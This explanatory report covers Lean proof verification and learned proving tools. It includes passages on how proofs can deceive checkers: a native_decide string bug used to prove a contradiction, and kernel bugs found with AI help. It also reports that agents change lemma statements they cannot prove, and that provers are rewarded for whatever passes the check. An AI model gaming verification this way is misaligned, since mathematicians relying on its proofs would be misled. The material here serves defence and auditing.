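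A proof can also stop compiling when Lean changes. Two of the 26 files in the Artificial Wasteland audit no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0, the newest release at the time. The mathematics was fine, and both files were repaired without changing any statement. The instructions for all but one of the files did not say which release to use, so a reader who followed them with the newest version could see errors in a valid proof. Anyone who publishes a proof should therefore name the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs.

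### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the Lean reference, the marks mean only that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. If one of those axioms is false, the marks don't show that the theorem is true.

The command `#print axioms` is the basic test. Most theorems in Mathlib depend on some or all of Lean's three standard axioms:

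- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one.

An author may add an axiom in good faith, to assume a known theorem that would take too long to formalize. But Rute thinks that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, and readers may soon decide that the proof isn't worth their time.

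*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the axiom list matters. Its short "proof" got blue check marks in Lean 4.33.1. It relies on a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. When the position was extremely large, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the original string. Lean normally reasons from the logical definition, but the tactic `native_decide` runs the compiled program and accepts its answer. By using both, Trail of Bits proved that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

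Trail of Bits found the bug while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. The kernel had worked correctly, and `#print axioms` listed an additional axiom for `native_decide`, so a proof that depends only on the three standard axioms can't have used this bug.

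The axiom list can also change for harmless reasons. Under Lean 4.36.0, eight theorems in the Artificial Wasteland files began to depend on `Classical.choice`, although nobody had edited them, because a routine fact about natural numbers had a different proof in the new release. The theorems were still true, but the site had claimed that they didn't need this axiom.

Printing the axioms is enough when the author is honest, but not when the code is designed to deceive, because Lean programs can change how Lean displays or processes other code. The Lean reference distinguishes "honest" code, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" code, which is written to trick the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This seems sensible even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because training rewards a prover for whatever passes the check.

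Comparator, the program that lean-eval uses to judge submissions, addresses this problem by keeping the statement and the proof in separate files. A person writes or reviews a "challenge" file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the prover supplies a "solution" file. The user also lists the theorems to compare and the permitted axioms, as shown in the settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index. According to a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the challenge statement using only the permitted axioms and that the Lean kernel accepts it.

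The guarantee holds only if the sandbox works, the kernel is correct, and the user has not compiled the solution beforehand, since malicious code in it could have altered the challenge file. SafeVerify, a similar program that PutnamBench's maintainers have used for some submissions, allows only the three standard axioms.

Comparator can't check whether the challenge file states the right theorem. OpenAI's code for the Lech paper is in a folder of comparator challenges, so Comparator can confirm that the solution proves Corollary 5.4. It gives no warning that the paper claims more.

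In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested the different checks on seven tiny files, six of them deceptive. All seven built successfully, and five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

| Type of file | Number | What exposed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | No flaw |
| Misleading definition or type | 3 | Reading the statement and definitions |
| Extra axiom or missing proof | 2 | `#print axioms` |
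| Proof that skipped the kernel | 1 | Running the proof through a kernel again |

A kernel written independently in another programming language also accepted the three files with misleading definitions or types, one of which counted 1 as a prime. Adding more kernels does not help detect this kind of flaw.

### Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

Because a Lean proof is data, anyone can write another program to check it. The main independent kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. If two kernels have different bugs, a false proof has to get past both, as one did in July 2026.

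On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. The proof was wrong, although it contained no `sorry` and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the flaw as bug 14576.

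As de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the flaw was in how the kernel handled certain nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its members. The natural numbers, for example, consist of 0 and the successor of every natural number. For nested types, the kernel generates a helper type. If a parameter of the original type wasn't used, it dropped out of the helper and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof hid an invalid expression in that position.

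Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. Nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel missed, but the older version of nanoda had a separate bug, which the hidden expression exploited. Nanoda's author had already fixed that bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

This wasn't the only kernel bug of the summer. The table below combines de Moura's account with the release notes from Lean (2026) for July and Lean (2026) for August.

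| Fixed in | What went wrong | Who found or exploited it | Would nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, July | A program running alongside the kernel could get a false proof accepted | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | — |
| 4.32.2, July | The kernel skipped a check on nested types (bug 14576) | Ramana Kumar, with AI | Yes, in its current version |
| 4.33.1, August | Whether two terms counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Yes |
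| 4.33.1, August | The kernel misjudged whether a term was a statement | Daniel Selsam, with internal models | No |
| 4.33.1, August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | — | Yes |

AI helped find most of these bugs. This is one reason to take kernel bugs more seriously than before, since a model that can find a bug for its developers could also use one to pass a check. Comparator gives only partial protection. It wasn't vulnerable to the first bug in the table, but according to the Lean release notes, some of the others affected it too unless the user also ran an external kernel such as nanoda.

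Neither de Moura nor Trail of Bits names a genuine theorem that turned out to depend on one of these bugs. Anyone writing ordinary Lean code would have been very unlikely to use bug 14576 by accident, because that code first passes through another program, which rejects the invalid expression before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's proof bypassed that program by sending the definition directly to the kernel. Maintained libraries also have to compile again under each new version of Lean, so a proof that relied on a bug would fail after the fix. A huge one-off proof doesn't get this second test unless somebody runs it again.

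Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, objects in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle and similar systems build complicated types outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in that construction can't lead to a false theorem. He also doubts the value of storing proofs for independent checkers, and knows of no case in which such a checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

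His first point is a good one, because bug 14576 was in the kind of machinery that Isabelle keeps out of its kernel, although he acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. The evidence on his second point changed within days, when de Moura reported on 1 August that Selsam had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel with the help of an AI specialized in security, and that nanoda caught them all. But a separate kernel may be only partly independent. Lean4lean, a third kernel, also had bug 14576, because its author had copied the design of that part from Lean's kernel.

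A mathematical proof that a kernel is correct would remove most of this risk. The *Lean4Lean* (2024) project set out to provide one and found a soundness bug along the way. In October 2026, Lean began shipping with a kernel called con-leche, the first one written in Lean with a complete consistency proof. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

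This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. A single command, `lake check --paranoid`, now runs a proof through con-leche, its Rust translation, nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's official kernel. All five accepted the 26 Artificial Wasteland files.

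Checking the largest AI-written proofs with external kernels is becoming impractical. De Moura warns that the current way of passing code to these kernels doesn't scale to the projects people now have in mind. One existing project has more than 50 million lines of Lean, about four times as many as the Fermat proof, and some people propose libraries of more than a billion lines.

### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

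Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who gives in only when forced to. Lean can fill the skeptic's role, but Friedman thinks that skepticism is also how mathematicians learn, and that a certificate from Lean leaves this learning out. For example, they try to imagine a straight line that crosses a circle three times, fail, and come to understand why it can't be done.

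Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, argues that Lean's logic deserves trust. Mathematicians usually work in set theory, while Lean uses type theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed that standard set theory can be expressed in a type theory like Lean's. Werner also showed that a version of that type theory can be expressed in set theory, if one assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce a contradiction in set theory with this assumption, and few mathematicians expect to find one there.

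Werner's result is about the logic, whereas the bugs of 2026 were in the software. Con-leche's consistency proof partly connects the two. Together with the independent kernels, it gives us strong reason to think that a fairly short Lean proof with a clear statement is more reliable than a proof that only a few referees have read.

Friedman's complaint still holds, because it is mainly about understanding, but it is less convincing as an argument about reliability. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and anyone who doubts a Lean proof can check it again with a different kernel, while nobody can rerun a referee's judgement. His phrase fits best where readers can't carry out the checks themselves, either because the code needs a machine they don't have or because the statement depends on thousands of lines of unreviewed definitions. A skeptic about the classification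 of finite simple groups used to have some 15,000 pages of argument to read, but now has about 5,600 lines of definitions, which a small group of experts could realistically get through.

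## Which learned tools run inside proof assistants?

Proof agents work on Lean from outside, but someone writing a proof may only want a command in the editor that closes the current goal in a few seconds. Isabelle users have had such a command, with a learned component, for more than ten years. Neural successors have beaten older automation in published tests, but none seems to have become as much a part of daily work.

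### The four steps of a hammer

A hammer is a tool that passes a goal to automatic theorem provers and turns their answer into a proof that the proof assistant can check. The best known is Isabelle's Sledgehammer. Blanchette, Greenaway and colleagues illustrate it in *A Learning-Based Fact Selector for Isabelle/HOL* with a goal about lists. Suppose ys is the result of applying a function f to every element of xs. The goal is to show that reversing both lists and then pairing up their elements gives the same result as pairing them first and then reversing. If f squares numbers and xs is [1, 2, 3], both orders give (3, 9), (2, 4), (1, 1).

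1. Sledgehammer selects premises, the facts most likely to help. In this example, it ranks the thousands of available facts and keeps 1,000.
2. It translates the goal and the selected facts into the simpler logics that automatic provers use.
3. It runs the provers, for 30 seconds by default. One of them, SPASS, quickly finds a proof that needs only the 5th and 17th facts in the ranking. One says that the two orders agree for lists of equal length, and the other says that applying f to a list doesn't change its length.
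4. It rebuilds the proof. Isabelle doesn't trust the outside provers, so Sledgehammer keeps only the names of the two facts and has Metis, a prover built into Isabelle, prove the goal again from them.

The user ends up with a single line that calls Metis with two facts, and Isabelle checks it like any other line.

The first step, premise selection, uses machine learning. Most automatic provers can't handle tens of thousands of facts, and they usually fail if the selection leaves out a fact the proof needs.

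### MaSh, a learned selector without a neural network

Sledgehammer's original selector, MePo, scores each fact by its symbols. The score is roughly k/(k + u), where k is the number of the fact's symbols that already occur in the goal or in facts selected so far, and u is the number that don't. This works badly when the key lemma contains many new symbols. Blanchette's team gives an example from the verification of cryptographic protocols, where one lemma shares two symbols with the goal and has three others, for an initial score of about 2/5. MePo ranked it 3,742nd, so the provers never received it.

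MaSh learns from earlier proofs which facts are likely to help prove a new goal. It describes each theorem by features such as its symbols, its types and small pieces of its formula, and combines two simple methods. The first, naive Bayes, estimates how likely a fact is to be useful from the features of the theorems it has helped to prove. If 50 known proofs use a lemma, and 40 of them prove theorems that mention list reversal, the lemma gets a factor of 40/50 = 0.8 for any new goal that mentions list reversal. MaSh multiplies these factors as if the features were independent. The second method, k nearest neighbours, finds the proven theorems most similar to the goal and recommends the facts used in their proofs.

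Rare features count for more, because a feature's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the total number of facts and n is the number that have the feature. With 10,000 facts, a feature that half of them have gets a weight of ln 2 ≈ 0.7, and a feature that only one has gets a weight of about 9.2. In the protocol example, MaSh's first 35 suggestions included all four lemmas that the proof needs.

Blanchette and colleagues tested the selectors on 4,896 lemmas from six Isabelle projects. The success rate peaked at 38.9% with MePo, when the provers received 724 facts, and at 48.2% with MaSh, when they received only 181. A carefully chosen set of 12 runs, mixing provers and selectors, proved 58.9% of the lemmas. Four processor cores can complete such a set in 30 seconds.

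The developers also wanted MaSh to need no configuration, extra clicks or maintenance, and to add no overhead for people who don't use Sledgehammer. A query takes a few hundred milliseconds. On its first run, MaSh may spend half a minute in the background learning from about 10,000 library facts, and it then learns new lemmas as the user proves them. Sledgehammer ignores suggestions to use facts that have been deleted from the library, and MaSh treats renamed facts as new. Everything still works after a big reorganization of the library, though MaSh's suggestions may get somewhat worse.

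MaSh comes with Isabelle, and Sledgehammer uses it unless the user turns it off, so many users probably don't know that it exists. In November 2012, Blanchette was still asking for volunteers to try it (*Sledgehammer machine learning*, 2012). Nearly ten years later, Blanchette and Kaliszyk list a further change to its code (*HOL/Tools/Sledgehammer/sledgehammer_mash.ML*, 2022).

### Neural premise selection

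A neural selector turns the goal and each fact into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and recommends the facts whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the goal's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, u·v/(|u||v|). If the goal's vector were (3, 4), a fact at (4, 3) would score 24/25 = 0.96 and a fact at (4, −3) would score 0. Developers train the network on finished proofs so that the facts used in a proof score higher than other facts. The program can compute vectors for the library's facts in advance, so for each query it only has to compute the goal's vector and quickly compare it with the stored ones.

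*LeanDojo* (2023) introduced open tools that extract the facts used in each proof in Lean's Mathlib library, along with the facts that were available at that point in the library. The accompanying model, ReProver, retrieves promising facts and then writes the next tactic with those facts in its input. It did better than both GPT-4 and a similar model without retrieval.

LeanDojo's main users have probably been researchers who needed training data. Its successor, LeanDojo-v2, is still under development in late 2026. *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) describes most earlier tools as separate research projects that may be outdated and take real effort to keep running. The new package can train a model on a user's Lean project, and it includes a code editor for mathematicians who don't want to set up Lean themselves.

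*Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of Isabelle's hammer with a neural network. The network first picks 1,024 facts by cosine similarity, usually out of 30,000 to 50,000. It then processes each of these together with the goal and ranks them again, which is slower but more accurate. The program tries Isabelle's own tactics with the top fact, the top two, the top four and so on, allowing two seconds for each try, and uses no translation or outside prover.

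Magnushammer proved 59.5% of 1,000 theorems from Isabelle's archive of formal proofs, compared with 38.3% for Sledgehammer. It still did better when trained on only about 4,000 examples. The main result allowed around 1,000 seconds of computation per theorem, or about 100 seconds on ten processor cores, but Magnushammer was also ahead under much lower limits. Mikuła and colleagues published their training data but do not list a tool that Isabelle users could install, and Magnushammer appears to have remained a research result.

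### Lean Copilot and LeanHammer

*Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) made ReProver available to ordinary Lean users. The package runs the model inside Lean, even on a laptop without a graphics card. The command `suggest_tactics` proposes next steps, and Lean tries each one and hides those that fail. `search_proof` looks for a complete proof by adding the model's suggestions to Aesop, a Lean tactic that searches with a fixed set of rules.

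Song and colleagues tested the package on all 168 theorems with tactic proofs in a Lean textbook. To imitate a user, they entered each proof one tactic at a time and tried the tools after each step.

| Tool | Theorems proved with no help | Tactics a person had to enter, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Aesop | 24.4% | 3.86 |
| `suggest_tactics` | 45.2% | 3.10 |
| `search_proof` | 63.7% | 2.08 |

The textbook's proofs average 5.85 tactics, so `search_proof` saved the user from entering nearly two-thirds of them. A real user would save less, because the simulated user always entered a correct tactic. The comparison also slightly understates Aesop's performance, because Aesop works best after someone has chosen rules for the subject.

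In January 2025, Reservoir ranked Lean Copilot as the second most popular Lean package, after Mathlib. By November 2026, Reservoir's *LeanCopilot* page showed only one package that depends on the tool. Neither figure measures daily use. An accepted suggestion replaces the command in the file, so a finished project doesn't need to list Lean Copilot as a dependency.

*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer, the first general-purpose hammer for Lean. LeanHammer starts with Aesop, which can apply selected facts directly or pass a goal to Zipperposition, an outside prover. If Zipperposition succeeds, Duper, a prover inside Lean, rebuilds the proof from the same facts. A small neural network, with 82 million parameters in its largest version, selects the facts. Lean sends the network any new lemmas from the user's project, so it can recommend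 facts that were not in its training data.

The default version of LeanHammer gave these results on 500 Mathlib theorems that Zhu's team had kept out of the training data:

| Facts supplied to LeanHammer | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 16.9% |
| ReProver's selection | 12.0% |
| MePo's selection | 26.3% |
| LeanHammer's neural selection | 30.1% |
| The facts in the human proof | 41.0% |

ReProver's selection gave worse results than no selection, probably because its developers trained it to help with the next tactic, whereas a hammer has to finish the proof. As the last row shows, LeanHammer fails on 59% of the theorems even when given the facts from the human proof, so a better selector alone could bring only limited gains. Many of these theorems need induction or arithmetic, which the hammer's provers don't support, and others involve types that the translation can't handle.

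The neural selector beats MePo, which needs no training, by only about four percentage points. But the two find different proofs, and together they reach 35.9%.

LeanHammer's maintainers are still active, and Reservoir lists a release for Lean 4.36.0 on 26 November 2026. In June 2026, Reservoir's *Hammer* listed four packages that depend on it: a demonstration, two AI tools and a formalization of Wigner's semicircle law, a theorem about random matrices. That is little visible use, but the count may miss some users, because here too a user can keep the resulting proof and remove the hammer.

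### Tactician and Graph2Tac

A new project is hard for a trained model because it contains definitions and lemmas that the model has never seen. Tactician, a package for Rocq, deals with this by learning while the user works. Its basic method, k nearest neighbours, searches the 1,000 most recent proof steps for goals similar to the current one and suggests the tactics that worked on them. Recent steps are especially useful because people often prove similar lemmas one after another.

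*Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) introduced a neural network that learns from definitions. Each definition is represented as a graph, and the network computes a vector for a new definition from its graph and the vectors of the concepts it uses. The network can then suggest a lemma that didn't exist during training.

The k-nearest-neighbour method and Graph2Tac were each tested on 2,000 theorems from unfamiliar packages, with ten minutes and one processor core per theorem. The k-nearest-neighbour method proved 25.8% when it could use recent proofs and 15.0% when it could search only the training data. Graph2Tac proved 26.1% with vectors for new definitions, and a version without them proved 17.4%. Each method proved at least 1.48 times as many theorems as CoqHammer (Rocq's hammer) or any other prover in the test. Running both for half the time each raised the total to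 33.2%, because they learn from different things.

The neural network did better only with long time limits. The Graph2Tac announcement in Tactician's *Changelog posts* still recommends the simpler method for searches of about a minute, which is longer than most people want to wait.

Tactician hasn't kept up with Rocq. Rocq Prover's *package coq-tactician* (2024) offers the neural edition for version 8.11 and advises against using that edition for anything else. In mid-2025, the newest ordinary edition that Rocq Prover listed was for version 8.19, although Rocq Prover (2025) had announced version 9.0 that March. As of February 2026, the latest item on Tactician's news page was Graph2Tac. CoqHammer may also lag behind, since the latest release in Rocq Prover's *coq-hammer Versions* in January 2026 was for version 8.20.

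### What a shipped tool has to do

Researchers can test a prototype on a rented server, with a fixed version of the library and ten minutes per theorem, but a tool for general use has to answer within seconds, on ordinary computers, in a project that changes every week. The tools above handle these constraints in different ways.

| Tool | Where the learned part runs | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
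| MaSh | User's computer | Part of Isabelle |
| LeanDojo | Researcher's computer, or a hosted model in version 2 | Version 2 in development |
| Magnushammer | Research servers | No installable tool |
| Lean Copilot | User's computer or a hosted model | Release for Lean 4.36.0 in November |
| LeanHammer | Shared server | Release for Lean 4.36.0 in November |
| Tactician with Graph2Tac | User's computer | No visible releases since 2024 |

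Learned tools involve a trade-off between speed and hardware requirements. LeanHammer takes 6.6 seconds on average. Premise selection takes about one second of that because a server does the neural computation. Lean Copilot can run its model locally, but its compiled package takes up 247 megabytes, compared with about 6 for LeanHammer. Hsiang and colleagues found that installing the software for local models took more than ten minutes. They cut this to a few seconds by sending requests to a hosted model, which can also be much larger than a local one.

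A hosted model requires a network connection and someone to keep paying for the server. According to Reservoir's *LeanHammer*, the tool falls back on MePo if the server doesn't respond. The user still gets an answer, but it may differ from the one they got when the server was working.

A learned tool can give different answers on different runs, which would be a serious problem if the call to it stayed in the saved file. Lean runs every tactic again when it compiles the file, so a colleague without an internet connection might be unable to compile a proof that worked yesterday. Sledgehammer, Lean Copilot and LeanHammer avoid this by producing ordinary proof code that replaces the call. The search can then be slow or unpredictable, since it only has to succeed once.

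Replacing the call doesn't keep the tool itself working after updates. In October 2025, a user reported in the Lean Community chat that installing LeanHammer with Lean 4.24 failed because of a missing file. Kim Morrison, who had written Lean's version of MePo, suggested that the user try the upgrade himself. A matching release came out six days later. Lean Copilot's October 2026 release, for Lean 4.35.0, also failed to build, according to Reservoir, although the next one works. Fixing such failures every month or so is dull work that rarely leads to a publication, which may be why academic tools often fall behind.

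Hand-built automation avoids most of these problems. Lean's `grind` tactic, added in 2025, contains no learned component. It assumes the goal is false and looks for a contradiction. It works out which expressions must be equal, applies lemmas library authors have marked for it, splits the problem into cases, and uses special procedures for arithmetic. In the evenness proof from the first section, a single call to `grind` can replace the three rewrites at the end, because the equations for a and b are in the context.

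`grind` runs wherever Lean runs and doesn't need a network connection. It limits the amount of work rather than the time, so a call that succeeds on a fast server also succeeds on an old laptop and can stay in the saved file. It comes with Lean, so there is no separate package to keep up to date. An update can still break a call, for example if someone changes which lemmas `grind` may use, but maintainers can repair it along with the rest of the library.

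The weak point of `grind` is premise selection. If nobody has marked the necessary lemma, the user has to know its name. A learned selector could supply the lemma, and Zhu and colleagues designed LeanHammer so that developers can easily add other tactics. They tested it on Lean 4.16, which predates the official release of `grind`, so their results don't show how much a neural hammer adds for someone who already has `grind`.

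### Have coding agents made these tools unnecessary?

Agents are much stronger provers than LeanHammer. In the Numina Fuse test, general-purpose models proved over 85% of the lemmas, while LeanHammer proves under a third of Mathlib theorems. The two sets of theorems differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. An agent can also do induction, search Mathlib and fix its own mistakes. LeanDojo-v2's editor offers a large hosted prover and a general-purpose AI agent alongside the older tools.

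Better models may also need less help with premise selection. Mikuła's team raised the success rate of Thor, a 2022 language-model prover, from 57% to 71% by adding Magnushammer. In the 2026 tests of AxProverBase, by contrast, library search helped least, though only on competition problems.

Built-in tools are still faster and cheaper than agents. At the Numina Fuse test's prices per lemma, 100 agent calls a day would cost between $4 and $53. Calls to LeanHammer and `grind` are free, and people who can't send unpublished or confidential code to a company can still use `grind` and Sledgehammer.

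Agents can also use these tools, calling a hammer as they would any other tactic. A successful call saves the agent from writing and repairing the proof of a routine step. Two of the four packages that depend on LeanHammer are AI tools, which is weak evidence that agents already do this.

Tools that only suggest the next tactic, like the basic mode of Lean Copilot, are the hardest to justify because they add little for someone who already pays for an agent. Hammers are easier to justify because they finish whole goals in seconds, though their value depends on how often they succeed where `grind` fails. A good test would be to run the same agent on the same unfinished project, once with `grind` alone and once with both `grind` and LeanHammer, and compare how many tokens it uses.

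## How do mathematicians use provers in their own research?

Mathematicians who described their work with provers in late 2026 mostly used general-purpose coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than specialized provers or hammers. They put a paper in a folder and ask an agent to formalize it. The agent works for hours or days, and the mathematician then checks that the final Lean theorem matches the one in the paper.

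In 2025, researchers could barely use an AI agent to formalize their own work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how a researcher used Claude Code that year to try to formalize a 2009 paper he had co-written on concurrent programs. He directed the agent step by step and got about halfway, with 2,535 lines of Lean. He thought it had probably taken longer than doing it by hand, mainly because the agent sometimes misunderstood a concept and built on the mistake without causing any error in Lean.

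### From a paper to a Lean proof

*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, 20 November 2026) gives instructions based on nine months of trial and error. It is mainly for mathematicians who want to know whether results they care about are correct, rather than for people who want to write code for Mathlib.

The first step is to install Lean, along with a code editor and a coding agent. The guide refers readers to a companion tutorial, Muñoz-Lahoz's *Autoformalize your Math*, which requires no serious experience with computers and starts with how to use a Linux terminal.

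The second step is to learn to read Lean statements, which takes much less time than learning to write proofs. The guide recommends the Natural Number Game and a game that its authors played with colleagues. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of the same theorem, one taken from Mathlib and one with a subtle error, and tried to spot the error. Suppose the theorem is that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 reaches a maximum there. The two versions could look like this:

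```lean
theorem version_one (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc 0 1)) :
    ∃ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry

theorem version_two (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc 0 1)) :
    ∀ y ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, ∃ x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1, f y ≤ f x := by
  sorry
```

In the first version, a single x has to work for every y. In the second, x can depend on y, so we can choose x = y, and the theorem is trivial even for functions with no maximum.

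The third step is to give the agent the paper and a basic set of prompts. According to the guide, these prompts should work for any paper that is under 150 pages and self-contained apart from Mathlib. The user then verifies the result and tidies the code for presentation.

When Liehr and colleagues began in February and March, they had to do much more than write prompts. They had to design or find workflows, write "skills" (files of instructions for the agent), and connect the agent to Lean through special servers. By November, most of this was unnecessary, though the guide still covers skills as a way to improve results. The authors expect much of their advice to be out of date within a few months.

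Requiring a paper to be self-contained rules out more papers than the page limit might suggest, because most papers cite theorems that Mathlib doesn't have. An agent can formalize those theorems too, but success on AutoformBench depended mostly on building the missing theory. The alternative is to assume the cited results. The pipeline in *Beyond the Library*, which doesn't formalize the proofs of prior work, produced Lean proofs for seven research papers, two of which needed no extra axioms. A proof that assumes cited results shows only that the paper's theorem follows from them.

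Even when the theory exists, a paper and its formal version can differ a lot. According to *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), predicting these differences often takes the most time. Strong models often use millions of tokens on a word-for-word translation before finding that it can't work. Some then give up, while others use millions more on workarounds.

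### Armstrong's runs

Scott Armstrong, who works on partial differential equations at Sorbonne University, finished his first large formalization with Julia Kempe in April 2026. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) lists what he and his collaborators formalized in two or three weeks that autumn.

| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, plus existence of Leray's weak solutions | About 48 hours | 414,000 |
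| Two further regularity theorems for the Navier–Stokes equations | About 48 hours | 208,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper on anomalous diffusion | About 36 hours | 270,000 |
| Paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol on Navier–Stokes solutions | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
| Paper by Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher on homogenization | — | 381,000 |

The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem limits the size of the set of points where a solution to the equations of fluid flow breaks down. The entries in the table total 1.36 million lines. Armstrong had also formalized two papers that he hadn't yet posted, one of which took more than a million lines. The anomalous diffusion paper needed about 1,900 lines of Lean per page.

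Armstrong mostly collects the sources and writes the instructions. For a known theorem, he prefers to supply several papers or books with different proofs. In his first prompt, he asks one agent to find the proof that is easiest to formalize, a second to audit the choice and a third to write a detailed outline. In the next prompt, he puts an agent in charge of up to 12 others. Most of them run on cheap models, and he estimates that the cheapest, GPT-6 Luna, gets about 80% of its work right. Stronger models repair the rest.

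The agents draw up a graph of the whole proof and write the key statements in Lean. Armstrong then has these statements "frozen" so that no agent can change them. Otherwise, an agent that can't prove a lemma may change what the lemma states.

He recommends a $200 monthly subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both, and has several himself. He also runs the agents on a server with many processors, because each agent compiles its own Lean code and one or two large projects can overload the machine.

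Armstrong describes this as easy, and people have told him that he is being falsely modest. But he had months of practice, he knows the mathematics well enough to judge the statements, and his agents follow skill files that he wrote and has now published. Ganesh (2026), in *AIProver*, tested the effect of such instructions on theorems with no public Lean version. Claude Code preserved the mathematical meaning in 41.9% of cases on its own and in 79.8% with AIProver added as a skill. Codex improved from 34.1% to 62.4%.

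These results don't quite contradict the guide's claim that special skills are now mostly unnecessary. A mathematician working on one paper can notice a failure and ask the agent to try again, and many benchmark failures are probably of this kind. But someone who runs an agent once and accepts the result should expect it to be wrong fairly often.

### Checking one's own proofs

Mitchell Taylor, one of the guide's authors, took a Lean course at ETH Zürich in autumn 2025 and says he was probably the worst student in the class. In February 2026 Jaume de Dios Pont, who had taught the course, suggested formalizing papers with language models. Within a month, they had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean.

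Taylor wants to use formalization while he develops a proof, as well as to certify the finished result. A paper of over 100 pages on partial differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together, and a mistake in one can spoil the others. Formalizing each part as soon as it is finished gives him a "checkpoint", so he can take bigger risks with the next one.

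*PaperFormalizer* provides the clearest record of errors that formalization exposes. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes an agent that first reviews a paper in ordinary language and then formalizes it in Lean. The tool's developers tried it on three of their own papers:

- In a paper on treatment effects, five of the seven results did not hold as printed.
- In a paper on neural causal models, 15 of the 29 results needed some revision. Two were false in a way that no repair could fix, but neither was a main result.
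- In a paper on optimal transport, all 12 results were correct as printed.

The paper on treatment effects studies how much a treatment changes an outcome when an unobserved shock is extreme. One of its main results is a formula for computing this effect from observed data. The paper assumed that, among cases with the same observed characteristics, treatment is independent of how each case would respond. But the proof needed this independence among cases that also had the same shock, which doesn't follow from the assumption.

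The reviewing agent found a counterexample in which half of the cases get the treatment. As the shock grows, the outcome under treatment grows in the treated half but would shrink towards 1 in the untreated half, although its overall distribution is the same in both. The observed data come only from the treated half, so the formula gives an effect of 3/2, while the true effect over both halves is 3/4. The developers kept the formula and added four conditions, including the missing one.

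The authors also had to decide what their paper meant. The agent spelled out 94 points that the text had left implicit and asked the authors when it couldn't tell which reading they intended. Authors also have to approve any repair that would substantially change a main result, because an agent working alone might choose the smallest logical repair and lose the part of the theorem they cared about most.

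Of the 48 results, 20 needed some change, though their authors had presumably thought them correct. Most of these repairs added conditions or weakened a bound. *Beyond the Library* also found a gap in a published proof from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Three papers by a tool's developers are too few to estimate how often published papers contain errors.

### Checking a machine's proof

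Mathematicians have more reason to formalize a proof if it came from a language model, since such proofs are often wrong in subtle ways. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that anyone who reports such a proof has a responsibility to supply a formal version. Under this proposal, the code doesn't have to meet Mathlib's standards, because writing code that does takes specialized knowledge that most authors lack.

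This is not yet standard practice, even at the laboratories, since most of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code.

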